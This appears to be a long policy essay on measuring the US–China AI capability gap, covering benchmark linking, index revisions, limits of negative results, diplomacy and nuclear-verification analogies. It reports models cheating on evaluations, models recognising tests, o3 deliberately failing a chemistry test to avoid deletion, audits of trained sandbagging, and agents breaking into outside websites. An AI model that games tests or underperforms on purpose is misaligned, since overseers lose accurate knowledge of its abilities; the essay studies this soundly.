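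METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were an extreme case of this problem. The model sometimes cheated, passing a task by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Depending on how METR scored those few attempts, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours (a long working day), 71 hours, or more than 270 hours (several weeks of work). The lowest figure must come from counting the attempts as failures, the highest from counting them as successes, and the middle one from leaving them out. If the suite had included plenty of 100-hour tasks, failures without cheating on the longest ones would have limited how much the scoring choice changed the estimate.

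When evaluators run out of sufficiently hard tests, they may have to rely on judgement. Globaia describes an assessment that METR published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment rests on a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A foreign government could check even less of such an assessment than of a secret benchmark.

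### Joining new tests to old

A long-term record of capability has to continue when individual tests are replaced. Price statisticians have a similar problem when shops stop selling a product. They record the prices of the old product and its replacement in the same month and attribute the difference between them to the change of product. They then count only the old product's price changes before that month and the replacement's price changes after it.

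Evaluators can do the same if some models take both the old test and the new one. Suppose one model's ability is 700 points on the old scale and 200 on the new, and another's is 820 and 300. The differences are 500 and 520, so the evaluator adds their average, 510, to every score on the new scale. The 20-point gap between the two differences gives a first idea of the error in the link. The random part of that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared models.

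The new test has to be in use before the old one is saturated. If the same model answers 100 questions on each test and scores 97% on the old one and 3% on the new one, both results carry little information, and the link between the two tests has a standard error of about 144 points. If it scores 70% and 30%, the standard error is about 54 points.

Each further replacement adds error. If four links each have a standard error of 15 points and the errors are independent, the chain has a standard error of 30 points. That is about two weeks of American progress at the 58 points a month implied by CAISI's May figures. But if every new set of tests favours American strengths, the errors don't partly cancel, and four shifts of 15 points add up to 60, or about a month of progress.

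An evaluator can avoid a link by running the old models on the new test, unless a developer has withdrawn them. An evaluator with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws it. Most of the Chinese models in the record are open-weight, so the Chinese side will be easier to measure again than the American side.

CAISI and Epoch AI in effect link all their tests at once by fitting old and new ones together. Six of the 15 benchmarks in CAISI's July fit were historical ones that no longer appear in its main results.

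Epoch AI's scale is less precise for some models than for others. GPT-5.1, which is close to the GPT-5 anchor, has a 90% interval of about ±1 point. The interval is about ±3 points for Claude Fable 5, the American record holder of June 2026, and nearly ±5 for the original GPT-4. Distance from the anchors probably explains part of the difference, and a shortage of tests hard enough for the newest models may explain more. At the trend of 14 points a year, three points equal nearly three months of progress. The estimated lag between two recent models should be somewhat more certain than that, because their scores share part of the error.

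### The same models on different tests

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026, each replacing the last. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 in January because the tests had become harder.

Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that it had held back changes during several major model launches to keep the index stable, but that frontier models were now improving too quickly to wait. It dropped GPQA Diamond, the science test, as saturated, and doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40%. Days later it raised that weight to 45%. Version 5 of the index followed in October, with half its weight on tests that were new or had replaced earlier versions.

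These revisions also changed the measured gap between countries. The table shows scores over time for Claude Opus 5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both at their highest effort settings. The August scores come from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The September scores come from Artificial Analysis and its comparison page *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and the latest scores come from its pages on *GLM-5.3* and Claude Opus 5.

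| Index version | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August 2026) | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | 51 | 45 | 6 |
| 5 (October 2026 onwards; apparently the version for Opus 5) | 44 | 32 | 12 |

The American lead quadrupled without a new release of either model. An earlier revision, in June, also widened the lead in another pair, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 eight points ahead in April, and the scores in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* put it 11 points ahead after the revision.

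Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. If the index were a simple success rate, the difference in ability that produces scores of 63 and 60 would produce 51 and 48 on a harder test, and 44 and 41 on a still harder one. The new tests must therefore have measured different abilities, or measured the old ones more sharply. The earlier versions may have understated a real gap because they included saturated tests and public questions that developers had trained for, in which case the wider gap is the better estimate.

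The choice of new tests may also have favoured the American models. GDP.pdf, added in September, tests models on questions about long documents. Models that accept images receive pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, but GLM-5.3 accepts only text. It scored 11%, compared with 26% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 33% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the test has a weight of 10%, the gap of 15 percentage points between GLM-5.3 and Fable 5.1 lowers GLM-5.3's index score by 1.5 points relative to Fable 5.1's. That penalty is fair if users need a model that can read charts, but it has little to do with reasoning or programming.

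AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, raises a different objection. It gives models long office projects, and AI judges compare the results in pairs. Since September the judges have been Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all American. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce judges' bias towards their own model family, but a panel without a Chinese model can't remove a preference that the American models share. But GLM-5.3 did well on AutomationBench-AA, another addition, scoring 62% to Astra's 69%.

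A change in grading affected scores much less than these changes in content. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its AI graders in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Linking versions through the models they share wouldn't settle which version is right. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the American model Opus 5 fell by seven points and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by 13, so the size of the adjustment would depend on which model was used. Using the average of ten would leave an error of three points for each model. Adding more shared models would help only if the differences between them were random, and in all three comparisons here the Chinese model fell further.

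A lag in months is less sensitive to a change of scale, because older American models also score lower on harder tests. The evaluator still has to find the American model that GLM-5.3 now matches, and a different choice of tests can change which model that is.

The index revisions weaken one of the stronger arguments that China fell behind in the autumn. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. By November, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points. Tom's Hardware treated the added benchmarks as a minor cause, but the example it gave, the Omniscience test, has been in the index since January. The new tests widened the gap between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 by nine points. If they widened the gap between the leading models by the same amount, they would account for more than half of the 15-point increase, and Anthropic's newer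 model would account for most of the rest.

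## Why a low score is weak evidence

CAISI's estimate that China was eight months behind in May 2026 combines the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do roughly what GPT-5 can with the claim that China had nothing better. The results support the first claim well, because the model solved the tasks. They support the second much less, because a model can fail a task despite having the ability it tests, and CAISI could only test the models it had access to.

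Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a common observation and adds that the grader is another source of doubt, since a different judge may score the same answers differently.

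A high score proves a capability only if the model achieved it without leaked answers or cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Testers can check a suspicious success by reading the record of what the model did. The record of a failure may reveal a broken tool, but it can't show what the model would have done with a better one.

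Poor testing that lowers American and Chinese scores alike may hardly change the estimated lag between the two countries, but it could keep a dangerous model's score below a legal threshold.

### What better tools can draw out

A model's first benchmark score can be far below what the model can do. In an early example from hacking, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type in one benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart recount that another group then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

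Newer models can also gain a lot from better tools. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong AI models build harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini without changing the model. The test had 3,900 questions about what different characters know, believe or want, and the builders could practise on a sample of 195 with answers. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 49% on its own and 91% in the best harness. Every builder, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, raised the score.

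Much of the gain came from ordinary code that took over reasoning the model did unreliably. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found that fixed rules could produce the answers. An attacker wouldn't care whether the model or the code did the work, so the combined result is what matters for security. But real networks are less regular than a benchmark with a few types of question, so a gain this large probably wouldn't carry over.

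Stronger models don't necessarily depend less on their tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points across harnesses, more than any other model's, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the gap.

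No single harness suits every model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that switching harness helped some models and hurt others on the same benchmark. They recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. CAISI mostly used a single generic agent, so its scores may understate what some models can do.

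Testers also have limited time and money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
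| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Still, the table suggests that the usual budget is nearly enough for some tests and far too small for others. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. CAISI's budget of one million weighted tokens might allow an agent about 20 million ordinary ones, so CAISI's hacking scores are probably somewhat low. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores with large budgets, so tests with a fixed budget could underestimate each generation by more than the last.

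A negative result can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) observes that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after further training, not after someone builds better tools around the same model. Anyone can build such tools for an open-weight model, and its developer may never hear of them.

### Underperforming on purpose

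A model can also score low because it or its developer is holding back, which is usually called sandbagging. A model might sandbag only when it recognises a test, so researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked how test-like each one was. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

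Models find it harder to recognise a test when it is realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at distinguishing test runs on ordinary tasks from the institute's everyday use of a coding agent. Capture-the-flag puzzles and exam questions are much easier to recognise as tests.

A model that recognises a test may not underperform on it, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models acted on what they recognised. The clearest example of deliberate underperformance comes from the same collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI's o3 model worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted, an incentive the researchers had planted. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, as summarised in CMS's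 *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, also found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to do this spontaneously. For the models CAISI has tested, weak tools and small budgets are therefore a more likely cause of low scores than deliberate failure.

It would be hard to tell from a model's answers whether it had recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open-weight models distinguished tests from ordinary conversation in their internal activity, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had done so. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was safely aligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

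A developer with a reason to want a low score could train a model to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors would notice. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three honest models, largely because the first team had given those models suspicious-looking habits. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

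Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that was holding back. It sometimes improved models that weren't holding back too, so a better score after training doesn't prove that a model was doing so. A government that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether anyone hid an ability, as long as training reveals it. But the experiment was small, with one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial test models may have been easier to restore than real models that hold back.

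Chinese developers have tried to weaken their models' hacking abilities before release. Taylor and colleagues note that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability can leave it in place but hidden. A low hacking score for Tencent's Hy4 could therefore mean that the ability is gone or that a little training would bring it back, even if Tencent tried in good faith to remove it.

### The model that nobody tested

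Testers can also run a test correctly but on a model that is not the developer's most capable. Anthropic gave UK AISI two versions of Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. If the institute had tested only the older version, it would have underestimated what Anthropic had built, even though Anthropic had hidden nothing.

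Some testers use an old model when a better one is available. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 12,202 academic papers and found that the models tested were typically about 10 points behind the best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A ministry that relied on published research to learn what AI cannot do would often be reading about the previous generation of models.

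Companies regularly keep their best models in-house for months, and a state could keep one secret for longer. Better prompts or bigger budgets do not help when testers cannot run the model.

### What "not found" is worth

An illustrative example shows how much these problems weaken a negative result. The numbers are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival state has a dangerous AI capability. A test correctly clears 95% of states that lack it, but it can also miss the capability in a state that has it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state has the capability after a "not found" result is:

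0.30 × *m* / (0.30 × *m* + 0.70 × 0.95)

Here *m* is the chance that the test misses the capability. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. The test clears 665 of the 700. If it misses the capability 5% of the time, it also clears 15 of the 300, so 15 of the 680 cleared states, or about 2%, have the capability. If it misses the capability 40% of the time, it clears 120 of the 300, so 120 of the 785 cleared states, or about 15%, have it.

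| | Test misses 5% | Test misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the test | 30% | 30% |
| Chance after "found" | 89% | 84% |
| Chance after "not found" | 2% | 15% |

Raising the miss rate from 5% to 40% barely changes what a "found" result means, but it makes the risk after a "not found" result seven times as high. In practice nobody knows the miss rate. Testers learn of a miss only when someone later gets the model to succeed, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, and they may never learn of a model that stays secret. An official who reads "not found" can't tell whether the remaining risk is closer to 2% or 15%.

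### How far open weights and repeated tests help

Repeated testing can make a low score stronger evidence. If three teams test the same model with a 40% miss rate and their errors are independent, three "not found" results reduce the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to about 3%. Open weights make this practical, because each team can build its own tools and train its own copy without asking the developer. CAISI can retrain GLM-5.2 to check whether it is performing below its ability, but a Chinese laboratory can't do the same with GPT-5.5. A low score for an open-weight Chinese model can therefore become much firmer evidence than a low score for a closed American one.

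The errors have to be independent, though. Three teams that all use Inspect's standard agent with a small budget will tend to miss the same things, so the second and third results will add little evidence. A result from a team with different tools and no stake in the first result adds more than another run by the first team.

Even with independent teams, some uncertainty remains. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training can draw out only abilities for which someone can supply examples, so it might not reveal attacks that no human has thought of. They also argue that a negative result is reassuring about misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. With open weights, attackers have the same access as the testers and can spend years working on the model.

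*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that if a model behaves differently on inputs that are rare in the test but common in use, testers who see only its answers will probably miss the difference. Suppose one in 100,000 test inputs is of this kind. A thousand attempts would have about a 1% chance of including one, and the testers would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

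None of this helps if a state withholds its model from testing. In the same illustrative example, suppose that one in five states with the capability hides its model, and that the test is always right about the models it receives. The result would be "not found" for the 700 states without the capability and the 60 that hid it, so a state with that result would still have about an 8% chance of having the capability. Only evidence from outside the test, such as intelligence or an inspection of data centres, could lower that figure. If every state with the capability hid its model, the chance after a "not found" result would still be 30%, the same as the official's estimate before the test.

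## How governments use and share the results

Governments have to make decisions about rivals before anyone knows how much a low score proves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. The capability scores supported the first claim, but the second depended more on CAISI's findings about security and censorship, which would have mattered just as much if DeepSeek's models had been the most capable.

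A measured lead doesn't determine how worried an official should be. In June 2026, a month after CAISI estimated that China was about eight months behind, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Bessent was talking about the future, so his statement is compatible with the estimate, but the estimate evidently hadn't reassured him.

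### Chips

People on both sides of the argument over selling advanced chips to China can cite the American lead. Supporters of sales can argue that the lead is secure enough for sales to do little harm, while opponents can argue that it is fragile and depends on the chip advantage. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes a similar split in Trump's cabinet, where Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China and Bessent has been more hawkish. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, also publicised the American lead.

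Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none. He added that China would then make its own. That argument depends on how good Chinese chipmakers are, which model scores do little to measure. Bessent relies on a separate judgement, quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind".

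Benchmarks also had little influence on the newest chip rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says the rules followed allegations that Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China. The allegations probably explain the timing better than any capability score, because Epoch AI's estimate of the lag was still close to its average since 2023.

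Benchmarks could be more useful for judging the restrictions after they take effect. According to Gulf News, the restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. If Chinese models fall further behind American ones over the next few releases, supporters will credit the restrictions. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which would also widen the gap.

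A steady lag would be just as hard to interpret. Critics could say the controls had failed to widen the gap, and supporters could say China would otherwise have closed it. Deciding between them would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, which no benchmark can measure.

### How large a lead would be enough?

In the debate over slowing AI development, by contrast, the size of the lead is part of the argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If they slow by more, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

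Suppose that the American lead is *L* months, that American companies drop to a fraction *s* of their usual pace, and that China keeps advancing at what used to be the American pace. China then draws level after:

*L*/(1 − *s*) months

An American lead of six and a half months over China would last six and a half months if American companies stopped completely, 13 months if they worked at half speed, and about 32 months if they worked at 80% of their usual pace. In each case, the United States would have given up six and a half months of progress by the time China caught up.

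A two-month error in the estimated lead would therefore change the possible slowdown by almost a third. The formula also leaves out distillation, which would allow a longer delay than the measured lead implies.

Amodei also wants to make the lead as large as possible, to leave more room to slow down. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, replied in December that nobody has said how large a lead is enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how large the lead would need to be. American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

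Better measurement can improve policy only if some result would lead to a different choice. If a government thinks no lead is ever large enough, it will try to extend its lead whether the estimate is six months or twelve.

A government could decide in advance how large a lead it would need before a slowdown. For example, if the slowdown delayed progress by three months, and the government allowed two months for errors in the estimated lead and one month for unreleased Chinese models, it would need a lead of six months, which is about what Epoch measures. These allowances are invented, and the one for unreleased models would be hard to defend, but officials who disagreed could at least argue about specific numbers.

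Qian argues that perceived threats influence policy more than benchmark scores do. People who fear a Chinese victory look beyond benchmarks to China's talent, electricity and data, or to its success in selling and spreading AI products. Qian considers much of this evidence misleading. China has many AI researchers, for example, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power to build frontier models without enough advanced chips.

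Qian's rebuttal about chips is persuasive. The argument that China has less electricity per person than the United States is much weaker, because a data centre needs spare power on its local grid, whatever the national average. Some of the worry about China is rational. Benchmark scores don't cover unreleased models, so an official who also considers chips and talent isn't necessarily being swayed by anxiety. But that official should be able to explain how a particular advantage would lead to a better model, and how soon.

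### A legal threshold based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a formal but secondary role. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

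The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

By this rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

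A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's size, training data, number of users, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations.

The amount of computation used in training is a convenient first test because a developer can calculate it before training starts and, unlike a benchmark, it has no questions or marking to dispute. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. At the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026. The Commission will probably have to rely more on benchmarks over time, or use its power to change the threshold.

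Using benchmarks in the law would create its own problems, including an incentive to score low. The definition also changes as the best models improve. A model that matched the world's best in 2024 may be far behind two years later, even though it still has any dangerous capabilities it had then.

The Act's threshold is the same for an American, Chinese or French model offered in Europe. The Commission can apply it without estimating any country's lead, and a Chinese developer can check the calculation for itself.

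### Testing with allies

Governments have so far shared measurement mainly with their allies. The international network of government AI institutes, which China has not joined, began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union.

In the network's first joint exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. The second tested models' safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. It also found that people still had to check the grading done by AI models. A third, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, mainly to learn how choices such as the number of attempts affect the results.

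These exercises mainly improved knowledge of testing methods, and none of them ranked countries. Ten friendly governments had to work through differences in settings and grading before they could compare results with confidence, and two rivals would have to do the same while suspecting each other's motives.

Britain and the United States have gone further by publishing joint assessments of particular models. Late in 2024 their institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' cooperation. Their July 2026 assessment, by contrast, covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found its cyber abilities weaker than those of American models. Britain's participation makes such a finding more credible to America's other allies, but Beijing has little reason to treat the two institutes as independent of each other.

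Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want to extend this cooperation to military alliances. In *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, they propose that NATO members share tests of how models handle foreign-policy decisions. Allied forces may use different models in the same operation, and CSIS found in its own experiments that smaller models, which suit military equipment in the field, behave differently from one another. A shared test could expose such differences before they cause trouble. Jensen and Atalan would also involve universities and independent researchers, because the credibility of American evaluations may matter as much as their accuracy.

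The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, first published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, such as language, problem-solving, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds roughly to full human ability. Experts use benchmark results and other evidence to decide which level AI has reached. At launch they placed the best systems mostly at levels two and three.

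The indicators help an education or labour ministry understand what AI can do without reading dozens of technical reports. But they are too coarse to measure a national lead, because American and Chinese models would usually be rated at the same level even if one country were six months ahead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no joint testing programme. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, however, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

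The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the two sides, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report on a commerce ministry briefing. The ministry placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reports.

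After Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a further round of the dialogue in November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

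Evaluation is on the American agenda for AI talks with China. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese statements after the September and November summits stress safety risks and human control but don't mention testing. In the Chinese press, however, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

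Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

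聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report published beforehand, confirmed that the governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. The known results since September are therefore a plan for an incident channel, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. The two countries haven't announced a shared test or an exchange of scores.

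Incidents seem to have done more than benchmarks to bring the governments together. In September, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November, he wanted joint guardrails, although the lead had not shrunk. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal.

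An incident channel would need its own agreed measurement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then need a threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to apply it, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November, was poorly prepared for that job.

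### Agreed tests between rivals

Ian Reynolds, also of CSIS, proposes a more ambitious use of benchmarks in *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*. Experts from several countries would design tests for AI in security roles. This would serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes war by accident or misunderstanding less likely. One test might measure whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation. Another could check whether an AI system that helps detect missile attacks is reliable and has safeguards against an accidental nuclear launch.

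The proposal's main strength is that it measures reliability instead of superiority. Neither the United States nor China gains anything if the other's warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, so each would want the other to do well on such a test. That is not true of a test of hacking ability.

Reynolds acknowledges that a state may hide a system that performs badly, or refuse to take part because testing would reveal what it has. He suggests that repeated contact between governments could build some trust, but states would still need an incentive to join. His own framing may make China less willing to join, because he presents agreed benchmarks partly as a way for the United States to lead on global standards, in line with an American plan to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set them.

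The tests themselves could also reveal too much. A realistic test of a missile-warning system needs examples of radar tracks or satellite images that the system might misread. A rival that saw them would learn which signals its opponent finds ambiguous, and could imitate those signals to conceal an attack. Designers could use invented countries and equipment, but a good score would then be weaker evidence about the real system.

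Publishing a national lead carries a different risk, because the United States and China may react to it in opposite ways. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. A published lead can therefore reassure the country that is ahead. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Announcing that China is six months behind might then encourage it to try harder. These are experts' judgements, and nobody has measured how a published estimate changes either government's behaviour.

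Sharing test methods is safer than sharing scores for secret systems, and it can start without a treaty, which Chan considers "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same public test on the same open-weight model, then exchange their settings and full records. Neither would have to reveal a private model or a secret task. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause in the prompts, the harness or the grading, as the allied institutes did with Llama.

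## Measured limits in earlier treaties and export rules

The United States and China could exchange test records without committing to anything. A binding limit needs a number that each side can measure well enough to tell compliance from cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level on a cyber benchmark. Governments have already tied security rules to technical measurements in a treaty on nuclear tests and in export controls on computers.

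### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the yield (explosive energy) of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state raised the figure to 150 after the defense secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits.

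An explosion's seismic magnitude comes from the first waves to reach a distant station:

m_b = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

*A* is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one wave cycle, and *C* corrects for distance. Analysts average the magnitude over many stations and convert it to a yield *Y* in kilotons:

m_b = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and the American ones came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site:

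Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be three times the limit.

| Actual yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
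|---|---|---|
| 44 kilotons | 5.68 | 150 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 kilotons |

The opposite mistake would have favoured the United States. A Soviet analyst who applied the Semipalatinsk formula to a 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have estimated its yield at 44 kilotons.

American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

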